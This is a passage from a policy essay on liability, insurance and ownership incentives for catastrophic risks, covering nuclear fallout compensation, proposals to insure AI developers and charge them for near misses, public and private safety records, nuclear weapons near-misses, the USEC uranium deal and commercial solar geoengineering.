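The state's immunity does not always hold. In *Prescott v. United States* (1992), another appeals court refused to use the same exception to end a suit by 220 people who had worked at the Nevada site. But the exception also protects the state when it supervises private firms. Logan cites a case in which the owner of Three Mile Island blamed the NRC for not warning it about possible equipment defects, and the court found the NRC immune.

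### Payment by consent

In 1990, after appeals courts had dismissed the lawsuits, Congress created a programme to compensate the fallout victims. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* calls the programme "partial restitution". People who had lived downwind of the tests and developed certain cancers could claim a fixed sum of $50,000 without proving that anyone had been negligent or that fallout had caused their illness.

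Because the payments depended on consent, Congress could also let them lapse. New claims stopped in June 2024 and resumed only after a budget law revived the programme in July 2025. Claims are open until the end of 2027, and the fund closes a year later, according to KTOO's *Compensation program for health damage from Alaska weapons tests is extended* (2025). The law also extended eligibility to more downwind areas and to people who had lived near waste from the wartime bomb project, Roll Call reports in *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025).

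It also doubled the downwind payment to $100,000. The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 05/26/2026* (2026) lists 33,027 claims under the new rules. Officials had approved 4,934 of them and rejected two, and the rest were pending. The programme's awards since 1990 exceed $3.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). Some exposed groups still get nothing. A bill in the House of Representatives would add several of them, including people from Guam, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*.

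For many victims the programme was better than a lawsuit, because it is very hard to prove that fallout caused a particular cancer. Even a sympathetic judge had rejected 14 of the 24 representative claims. But the programme was almost useless as a deterrent. Congress created it nearly four decades after the first Nevada test, and long after it had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Even the higher payment is only 1% of the $10 million at which US agencies value a life.

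Taxpayers supplied the money, and they would also have supplied it if the victims had won in court. A company's owners lose money when it pays damages, and they may replace the managers. But the officials who took the risk lose nothing when a government pays, unless voters or legislators punish them.

### Insurance for AI

AI developers have neither Price-Anderson's liability cap nor its compulsory insurance. Many proposals for insuring them come from Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

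Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear insurance proposes making developers alone strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. Trout also gives a reason for insurance unrelated to bankruptcy, which is that the developers who get furthest ahead are probably those who most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay according to someone else's estimate.

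Commercial insurers are a long way from offering such cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, comes from policies they wrote for other risks and never priced for this one. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Past claims are a poor guide to future ones because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers also prefer risks that don't all go wrong together, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce many claims at once.

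Trout and colleagues think insurers that cooperate could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030. For the largest disasters, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes human control, they suggest a mutual insurer for developers, bonds whose buyers lose money after a catastrophe, and government support.

It is also uncertain whether AI insurers would make developers safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or made only superficial checks. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision outweighs the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout therefore favours a narrow rule requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialized insurer rather than a subsidiary of their own. That insurer would have to judge a developer's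 care by testing its models and trying to make them misbehave. If those tests miss the dangerous faults, Shavell's warning applies, and compulsory insurance could leave developers less careful than before.

### The expectation of a bailout

A firm that expects the government to rescue it has less to fear from a disaster, even if it is legally liable. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Trout reasons that the government is therefore already the insurer of last resort and might as well charge for the coverage.

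Under this proposal, a developer would pay the government a fee before each large training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used and the estimated risk. Experts, including developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey, and a scoring rule would pay the most for answers that turned out more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a firm's own answer when setting that firm's fee. Developers could lower their future fees by making their systems safer, and the government would spend part of the revenue on safety research.

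The fee for a government guarantee has to track the risk closely. The government once charged reactor operators according to their plants' power output. Trout notes that this gave operators no reason to reduce risk except by limiting plant size.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would use the courts to charge for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases, where compensation is still possible, if the accident resembled one that could have been far worse.

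Suppose a new AI model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer can expect about ten related but smaller accidents to reach court, a judge could add $100 million to the damages in each. The developer would then expect to pay the full $1 billion before any disaster that could destroy the courts.

Weil also wants strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the article, explains that under current law victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that not building the system does not count as one. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous abilities of their models. Weil was still presenting all three parts of the proposal in a February 2026 talk, according to Harvard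 Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Existing law is an obstacle, because American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow such damages, and with a statute developers could also know about them before the first accident. Trout objects that the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would have to guess at the probability of a catastrophe, and developers might choose to spend money on good lawyers instead of safety.

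The proposal also depends on near misses. In the example, if the developer saw only a one in ten chance of a smaller accident, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion. At one in 1,000 they would have to be $1 trillion, and most developers would be judgment-proof again. Weil concedes, in replies to readers of the summary, that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few warnings. It also wouldn't help if they learned to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. To address this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would need a good understanding of the technology to apply that test.

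Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits only as a "gap-filler" until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers put other people at risk.

Weil's plan works only against a holder that victims can sue. If the US government trained an advanced model itself, the Federal Tort Claims Act would rule out punitive damages, and after *Allen* a court could well treat the choice of safety tests as a policy judgment. Hiring a private contractor would change little if the government promised to pay the contractor's damages, as it does for nuclear laboratories. Congress could consent to such suits in advance but has shown little sign of wanting to.

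After an extinction there would be no courts, so neither a state's immunity nor a company's bankruptcy would matter. Trout observes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, so they have no financial reason to prevent such a catastrophe to avoid paying for a rescue later. A government can still make a company pay for the risk beforehand, through a fee or damages for a near miss. If the government itself takes the risk, it would have to impose that charge on itself.

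## Safety records under different owners

In the United States, cities and companies run the same kinds of power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same federal laws, so researchers can check whether governments obey the rules they impose on companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how often public and private facilities broke two environmental laws, and how often regulators punished them for it.

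### Governments that break their own rules

Konisky and Teodoro used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments, mostly local ones, owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The researchers estimated the effect of public ownership, allowing for each facility's size, past violations, state and year, and the surrounding county's income and ethnic make-up.

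| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
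| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps are smaller than the percentages make them seem. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. High-priority violations, which are usually failures to meet pollution standards, occurred at 5%, and public ownership added about one point to that as well. When Konisky and Teodoro included all the other kinds of facility in the federal air pollution records, the public ones still did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

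The widest gap was in monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples or report the results on time. These violations are probably the best test of management, because health violations depend partly on how clean a utility's water source is.

Konisky and Teodoro had predicted this pattern, because obeying the rules is harder for a public manager than for a private one, and the consequences of breaking them are milder. A company that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers, but a city's water manager has to persuade elected officials to raise rates, which they may be reluctant to do for fear of voters.

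Punishment works less well on a public body. A fine on a city falls on the same people the regulator is trying to protect. A regulator can drive a company out of business and expect another to take its place, but the Environmental Protection Agency can't close the US Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings and court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, but Congress then exempted the dam.

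In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested, based on such cases, that people who want strict regulation may have to favour leaving daily management in private hands.

Konisky is more cautious about privatization, saying in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that it could help but could also reduce accountability. In the policy brief *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) list other remedies, including subsidies to help public bodies comply. Public hospitals and utilities often serve people whom private ones turn away, which may also explain some of the gap in compliance.

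Most of the regulators in the study belonged to a different level of government from the facilities they regulated. The conflict of interest is worse when one agency both promotes a technology and regulates it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) recounts how activists in the early 1970s accused the Commission of hiding its own engineers' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the Commission and gave safety regulation to the NRC, which opened in 1975.

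### Reactors exposed to market prices

The private utilities in these records often had a local monopoly, so they faced little competition. Nuclear power offers a better test of how competition affects safety. From the late 1990s, as states deregulated electricity, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent producers that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

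*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of nationwide trends and of lasting differences between the two groups. Safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors were generating about 10% more electricity, which could easily have led to more accidents. Hausman points out in a summary of the work that the estimates are imprecise because the safety events studied are rare.

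Hausman's explanation is that an independent producer earns nothing while its reactor is idle. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at, say, $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut and saves little, because fuel is a small part of its costs. A fault that closes it for a month costs almost $29 million in lost sales, plus repairs. A regulated utility had less to lose, because regulators set its prices to cover its costs.

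This incentive can also work against safety. An operator who finds a worn part loses $960,000 for each day the plant is stopped to replace it, but loses nothing by continuing to run unless the part fails. A consumer group made a similar objection in 1988, when California planned to pay the private owner of the Diablo Canyon plant based on the plant's performance. State regulators responded by creating an independent safety committee, which, according to Benson, can investigate and hold public meetings but cannot give the plant orders.

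Hausman relies on the federal regulator to solve this problem. The threat of lost sales makes an owner careful only if the regulator will shut an unsafe plant, and Hausman doubts that the result would hold under weaker regulation. The owner's incentive to prevent the worst accidents is also too weak, because the Price-Anderson Act limits its liability.

The improvement may be smaller than Hausman first estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found that the sales had a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. The effect of a real change in management should not depend on two particular years. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the criticisms. Neither side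 found that the sales made reactors less safe.

These studies provide little evidence about state ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too. One exception was New York's state power authority, which sold two reactors in 2000. In most of the other sales, the plant stayed privately owned, but the way its owner made money changed.

Benson's 2022 paper separates the effect of private ownership from the effect of exposure to the market. Benson counted the reports that 115 US reactors had to file between 1984 and 2020 about events such as emergency shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. Reactors that had moved to independent producers filed about 17% fewer reports than similar reactors that had not. Privately owned reactors filed between 14% and 21% more than publicly owned ones, although this difference was not statistically significant. Benson warns against treating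 either difference as proof of cause. If both are causal, private ownership makes a reactor slightly less safe and exposure to the market makes it safer, so a simple comparison of public and private plants would mix two opposite effects.

Both effects are small compared with others in the same data. By 2020 a typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports than it had in 1984. Reactors that underwent longer reviews before receiving their operating licences also tended to file fewer reports. The average review became almost four times as long after a court ruling in 1971, and Benson associates an increase of that size with 42% fewer reports. Experience and scrutiny may therefore matter more than the type of owner.

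Owners can also lower their recorded number of incidents by leaving some unreported. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care. A closely monitored plant could therefore look more dangerous than one that hides its mistakes.

Evidence from other countries concerns reliability rather than safety, with reliability meaning how much of the time a plant can run. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) examined reactors in 38 countries and found that market reforms had greatly improved reliability in the United States and Canada but had done little or nothing elsewhere. French reactors, run by a single national monopoly, were once more reliable than American ones. One study attributed this partly to standard designs and the ease of passing lessons between plants. From 2009 to 2018,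 however, French reactors were available 73% of the time and American ones 92%.

State-owned plants can also improve without being sold. Some Indian states transferred their coal plants to separate state-owned companies, and unplanned outages fell by a quarter. Benson's explanation for such reforms is that a company that only generates power has its own accounts, so its managers can't hide poor results among those of a larger organization.

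### Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima

None of these studies can measure the risk of a major disaster, because there have been too few such disasters to compare, though both private and state owners have had them.

The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant and employed its designers, operators and inspectors. In April 1986, one of the plant's reactors exploded during a test of its emergency power supply. The operators had disabled safety systems to run the test. The reactor also had a design flaw that could make its power surge when they tried to shut it down, and the designers had not properly warned them. About 30 people died within a few months, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 people from their homes that year.

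In December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas, killing thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the factory. The factory was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical stable. Hausman warns of a similar danger at nuclear plants, where an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to pay for repairs.

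The Fukushima reactors belonged to Tokyo Electric Power, a shareholder-owned company. In 2008 its staff received a calculation that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the plant, which was prepared for about six. Managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall, and a wave of roughly the predicted height hit the plant in March 2011. A higher wall would have cost money immediately, and in almost every year it would have made no difference.

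Tohoku Electric, like Tokyo Electric, was owned by shareholders, and its plant at Onagawa was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima was. But the company had built the plant on higher ground, and the reactors shut down safely. Private ownership therefore can't fully explain what happened at Fukushima. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry also blamed collusion between Tokyo Electric, the government and the regulators.

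Counting accidents would not settle which kind of owner is safer. States ran the plutonium works at Windscale in Britain and near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which both had serious accidents in 1957, and the Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk that leaked anthrax in 1979. A private utility ran Three Mile Island. But states took on some of the most dangerous work, often when the technology was new, so they might have had more accidents even if they were just as careful as private owners.

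Accidents often have similar causes under either kind of owner. Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* notes that investigators blamed organization and management at least as much as technology for the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, and the Fukushima nuclear accident. A government agency ran the shuttle, and private companies ran the rig and the nuclear plant.

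### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

States have never detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan challenges the idea that this record reflects great care. Using formerly secret American documents, he found many incidents that could have ended badly. In one, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack.

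Sagan used these records to test two theories of accidents. One holds that a well-designed organization can run a hazardous system with almost no serious accidents, and its supporters point to the safe operation of US aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions for this, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, and a habit of learning from near misses. The other theory, normal accident theory, holds that serious accidents are rare but unavoidable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others.

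The nuclear records gave more support to the second theory. In a conference paper of the same name, Sagan explains that backup devices make a system more complex and can introduce hidden faults that disable several safeguards at once. The people involved also find it difficult to learn from mistakes because they have careers and budgets to protect. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also doubt that the lessons of high-reliability organizations apply well to complex, high-risk systems.

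The journalist Eric Schlosser, whose history Blair (2014) reviews, obtained a document showing that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Thirty-two of the accidents were serious.

One of the worst accidents happened in 1980 near Damascus, Arkansas. Sagan describes it in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar. A repairman dropped a socket from a wrench, and it fell about 70 feet and pierced a missile's fuel tank. The local commander wanted to open the silo and let the fumes out, but headquarters overruled him. Hours later the missile exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo. The warhead, more than 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, did not detonate, but one of the two men sent in to stop the leak died. The secretary of the Air Force still told reporters that the missile was "perfectly safe".

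The Air Force had no sales to lose, but it had its own reason to resist safety precautions. It needed weapons that would always work when ordered, and a device that prevents accidental detonation might also prevent a deliberate one. Engineers at Sandia, a contractor-operated laboratory, designed safer weapons and spent years persuading the Pentagon to adopt them, often against opposition from senior Air Force officials who feared the changes would reduce readiness.

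Extra checks sometimes failed because everyone relied on someone else to do them. In 2007 an air crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing they were conventional ones. Nobody had looked closely at the missiles, and the bomber sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

According to The Nation, the government rejected almost all claims from nuclear weapons factory workers with radiation-related diseases for decades, until research sponsored by the Department of Energy found excess deaths at 14 of its sites.

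This counts against the idea that states are naturally careful with weapons that could destroy them. It cannot show that companies would do better, because no company has ever held a nuclear weapon.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose one owner runs a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a risk of one in 100,000. After 50 years, the first still has a 95% chance of a perfect record, and the second is almost certain to have one. Anyone who judged them by their records would probably rate them equally safe, although the first is a hundred times more dangerous.

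The same problem affects the record on nuclear weapons. If the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, 80 years without an accidental explosion rule out only a constant risk above about 3.7% a year. Evidence from near misses has tended to make the risk look worse. Bennett writes that studies of the Cuban missile crisis and of a 1983 NATO exercise revealed dangers much greater than leaders had understood at the time.

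Preventing small accidents is also different from preventing large ones. In 2010, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to a worker when the rig exploded and killed 11 people. Rules about ladders and helmets can produce such a record without making a blowout any less likely. Hausman acknowledges a similar difficulty in studying reactors, having to assume that plants with fewer minor incidents are also less likely to have a disaster.

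A run of harmless failures can make people less careful. Before 2003, foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank and struck the craft on many flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA's managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, until one destroyed Columbia that year and killed its crew of seven.

Airlines became safe by learning from failure. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that civil aviation has accidents every year and that investigators analyse each one carefully. Reactor operators learn similarly from shutdowns, and losing nearly a million dollars a day during one gives a company a strong reason to do so. A technology that could end humanity might give its holder no smaller failures to learn from. Even if it did, they would help the holder prevent a catastrophe only if they had the same causes.

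An owner also has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Each year that Tokyo Electric went without a higher seawall, it saved money and nothing went wrong. A government that left out the same precaution would also save money.

An outside regulator can refuse a licence or order a shutdown before an accident happens. The NRC can do this to a private reactor in the United States, and the reactor's owner has no authority over the NRC. When a state owns the technology, the order has to come from another part of the same state, and Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that officials are more reluctant to punish a public body than a private one, even for air pollution.

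## Profit as the holder's aim: uranium enrichment and solar geoengineering

The profit motive can make a reactor's owner more careful, but it does not always favor safety. In the 1990s an American company was responsible for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, but for a time it would have earned more if Russia had stopped selling. Today a start-up is developing particles to dim the sunlight reaching the Earth, and it will earn nothing unless a government decides to use them.

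### Turning warheads into fuel

The Soviet Union left hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in many nuclear weapons, in the care of institutes that could barely pay their staff. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy it. In February 1993 the United States and Russia signed an agreement under which Russia would, over 20 years, dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons and sell it as fuel for American power stations. In *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, published in Arms Control Today, Neff wrote that this was enough for more than 20,000 weapons. The money would also go to the closed cities whose scientists might otherwise sell their skills elsewhere.

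Russia expected about $12 billion, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. About $8 billion was for enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The other $4 billion was for the natural uranium it would have taken to make the same fuel from scratch. The industry prices enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort involved.

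The American buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). Congress created it in 1992 as a government-owned company to take over the Department of Energy's enrichment business. USEC resold the diluted Russian uranium to utilities, so in theory the programme would cost taxpayers nothing. In July 1998 the government sold USEC to investors, which brought the Treasury about $1.9 billion, but kept it as the country's only agent for the Russian deal. Unlike a contractor that runs a laboratory for a fee, USEC kept whatever margin it could make.

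### Why the deal could hurt its own buyer

USEC leased two enrichment plants from the government. Together they ran most efficiently at about 13 million SWU a year, roughly the most USEC could sell. From 1999, about 5.5 million SWU a year would come from Russia instead, leaving the plants half idle. USEC told investors that buying a SWU from Russia cost substantially more than producing one more itself. Neff calculated in 1998 that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the Russian deal collapsed.

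Destroying bomb material had an external benefit that went to the whole world, and USEC's shareholders received no more of it than anyone else. While the government owned USEC, it could tell the company to accept lower profits for the sake of security, but private shareholders expected a return.

USEC also competed with Russia. A 1996 law left Russia to sell the natural uranium part of each delivery for itself, although trade restrictions limited its sales in America and Europe. The Department of Energy had transferred about 73 million pounds of natural uranium to USEC, partly to make the company more valuable to investors. In its prospectus, USEC disclosed plans to sell more than 60 million pounds by 2005. Forecasts of the uranium price soon fell by up to 40%, and three Western companies that had provisionally agreed to buy Russia's uranium wanted new terms.

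In September 1998, five weeks after the sale of USEC, President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the deal. Clinton talked him out of it. The next month Congress provided $325 million to buy the uranium that Russia had been unable to sell, about a sixth of what the government had raised by selling USEC. USEC's sales were probably only part of the problem. In a letter that USEC passed to GAO, one mining executive blamed the world's many other cheap sources of uranium.

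### The delivery record

The table shows how many tonnes of weapons uranium Russia was due to dilute each year and how many it actually diluted. The governments' agents had raised the targets in 1995 and 1996 so that Russia would earn more.

| Year | Original contract | Amended contract | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 1996 | 10 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 1997 | 10 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 1998 | 10 | 24 | 19.1 |
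| 1999 | 10 | 30 | 24.3 |
| Total (rounded) | 50 | 94 | 74.8 |

By the end of 1999 Russia was about 19 tonnes behind the amended schedule, though well ahead of the original one. Equipment trouble in 1995 accounted for about four tonnes of the shortfall, and interruptions to deliveries for the rest. GAO counted five interruptions by October 2000. In three of them, Russia halted shipments because it could not sell its natural uranium. Another began when shipping cylinders from USEC turned out to be defective. The fifth came in May 2000, when Russia feared that a Swiss company with a legal claim against it would seize the payments. Shipments resumed after Clinton issued an order protecting the money.

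USEC paid Russia consistently and accepted deliveries on time, and officials from three parts of the government told the auditors that it had done its job satisfactorily. Its responsibility for the delays is indirect. If its uranium sales helped push down the price, they also made it harder for Russia to sell, and so contributed to the stoppages.

In the autumn of 1999 USEC considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. The price it paid Russia was fixed, while the market price of enrichment had fallen. USEC was still making money on the Russian material because it resold it under older contracts at higher prices. It wanted compensation for profits it had expected at the time of the sale but would no longer make. The Secretary of Energy replied that USEC's real need "may be much lower, or zero".

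A committee of officials was supposed to have a procedure ready for replacing USEC but did not. It still had none a year later, when a National Security Council official told GAO that a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign. The Department of Energy thought GAO was overstating the problem, since USEC would have had to keep buying until the end of the calendar year after it resigned. As it turned out, the government refused to pay and interviewed several companies that might take over. In December USEC announced that it would stay because leaving would cost it more in the long run.

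### Were the company's interests and the country's aligned?

In May 2000 USEC proposed that from 2002 it would pay Russia the average of published prices over the previous three years, less a discount of 12% or 13%. A month later it announced that it would close one of its two plants, and in December it asked the government to act against its European competitors for selling too cheaply. Both steps tended to raise American prices, but because USEC would pay a three-year average, Russia would receive the increase only slowly.

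In *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (June 2001), Neff calculated that under this formula USEC would pay Russia about $73 per SWU, down from about $90 under the existing contract, for material it could resell for $105. Neff feared that Russia would lose patience with such a bad bargain and stop selling.

Philip Sewell, a senior vice president of USEC, replied in *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*. He had negotiated the first contract with Russia in 1993 as an official at the Department of Energy, then joined USEC a few months later. He objected that Neff had ignored USEC's costs, such as transport and a large stockpile in case Russia stopped deliveries again. The yearly costs he quantified came to $11 million, or about $2 per SWU, which would not have changed Neff's picture much, but he gave no figure for the stockpile. His better point was that a three-year average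 would protect Russia whenever prices fell.

Sewell also argued that USEC's commercial interests matched the country's security interests, and that the government routinely relies on private companies for submarines and stealth aircraft. But a shipyard earns more by delivering more submarines, while USEC in 1998 stood to earn less by taking more Russian uranium.

Joseph Stiglitz had opposed the sale as chairman of Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), he said that the council had expected a private USEC to do whatever it could to slow the flow of Russian uranium, and had doubted that regulators could prevent this. USEC had already turned down a Russian offer to sell much more uranium, and had made a payment that Stiglitz could interpret only as "hush money" to keep the agreement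 secret. USEC's representatives then assured officials that they would never slow the deliveries, unaware that some people in the room knew about the agreement.

Neff evidently describes the same episode. In July 1996 Russia offered to raise 1997 deliveries to 18 tonnes, and USEC offered to take 12. The contract was amended to 18 tonnes that November, after the government intervened, but only 13.4 tonnes arrived. Neff blames USEC for the shortfall, but Russia was partly to blame because it had halted shipments for much of 1997.

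The government still owned USEC at the time. Congress had told the company to run itself like a business and prepare for a sale, and its managers were already doing so two years before it had any private shareholders. Aiming to make a profit was enough to create the conflict. After the sale, the government could no longer settle such a dispute by giving the company an order as its owner.

Shelby Brewer, who had run the government's enrichment business in the early 1980s, told the same hearing that blaming the Russian deal for USEC's troubles was a "red herring". By then USEC's production costs exceeded $95 per SWU, so Russian material was cheaper than its own. Brewer's account seems to contradict Stiglitz's, but both could be right. While USEC kept two plants open, it had to pay most of their running costs regardless of output, so enriching a little more uranium cost it little. Once it decided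 to close one, it needed Russian supplies to serve its customers. By 2001 USEC wanted to buy more from Russia than the deal required, as long as the price was low. Its financial interest in the deal had reversed within three years, although the uranium was just as dangerous as before.

In May 1998, before the sale, Neff warned the State Department and the National Security Council that USEC's uranium stocks could wreck the deal, but Treasury and White House officials who favoured privatization prevailed. On 26 June Senator Pete Domenici, a co-author of the law that authorized the sale, wrote to the national security adviser with the same concern. The Treasury filed the prospectus three days later, and according to Arms Control Today, Domenici never received an answer.

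Stiglitz testified that one motive for the sale was Clinton's promise to balance the budget, since the proceeds counted as income even though the government was only exchanging an asset for cash. So the government also put money ahead of security. The officials who wanted the proceeds had little reason to worry about the deal, because its failure would have been another department's problem.

In 2002 the two governments approved a market-based price, and Russia continued its deliveries. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013, completing the 500 tonnes on schedule. USEC filed for bankruptcy three months later. A profit-seeking agent had carried out one of the most successful disarmament programmes in history, but it had needed a lot of help, including the $325 million from Congress, a presidential order and a Russian government that was willing to keep negotiating.

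### A company that sells shade

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. The most studied method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. It could reduce global warming fairly quickly, but it might also disrupt weather patterns in countries that never agreed to it. Because it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, the spraying would have to continue until people had cut emissions and removed enough of the gas.

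Mihara notes that until recently nonprofits and public institutions did most of the research on solar geoengineering. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023 by nuclear physicists who used to work for the Israeli government, wants to turn it into a business. In October 2025 it raised $60 million from investors including Lowercarbon Capital, an American climate fund, and the Agnelli family's holding company. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, describe this as the largest funding round for any company of its kind. The round brought Stardust's total to $75 million, and Young (2026) gives the same total for September 2026 in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*.

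Stardust hopes to win government contracts to make the particles, spread them and monitor the results. In a 2023 presentation, it told potential investors that it aimed to demonstrate gradual cooling in 2027, according to Slashdot's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*, which quotes an investigation by Politico. The presentation also forecast full-scale global use as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

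If a fifth of that revenue were profit and the contracts lasted 20 years, Stardust would make $6 billion in total. Raising the chance of such contracts by one percentage point would be worth $60 million, before discounting for the long wait. That is most of the money Stardust has ever raised. If governments study the idea and reject it, Stardust's investors probably lose everything. A university studying the same question would not have this financial stake in the answer.

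This gives Stardust a reason to make its particles safe as well, since governments are unlikely to buy something their own scientists distrust. Yanai Yedvab, its chief executive, says the company assumed from the start that it would have to prove its system safe and controllable. The incentive is strongest for faults that a buyer can find before signing a contract, such as toxicity, which a laboratory can test. It is weaker for effects on the monsoon, because nobody can fully test in advance what millions of tonnes of particles would do, and Stardust would have been selling its product for years by the time the answer was clear.

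### Patents, secrecy and lobbying

No company can patent the sulphur that volcanoes emit. Stardust is instead seeking patents on a new particle, which it says would avoid the acid rain and damage to the ozone layer that sulphur can cause. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* argues that this solves the least important problem. Researchers favour sulphur because they have long experience of its effects in the atmosphere, whereas a new particle might have effects that nobody has thought of. A public programme could choose the best-understood material, but a company that needs something to sell has a reason to prefer one it can own.

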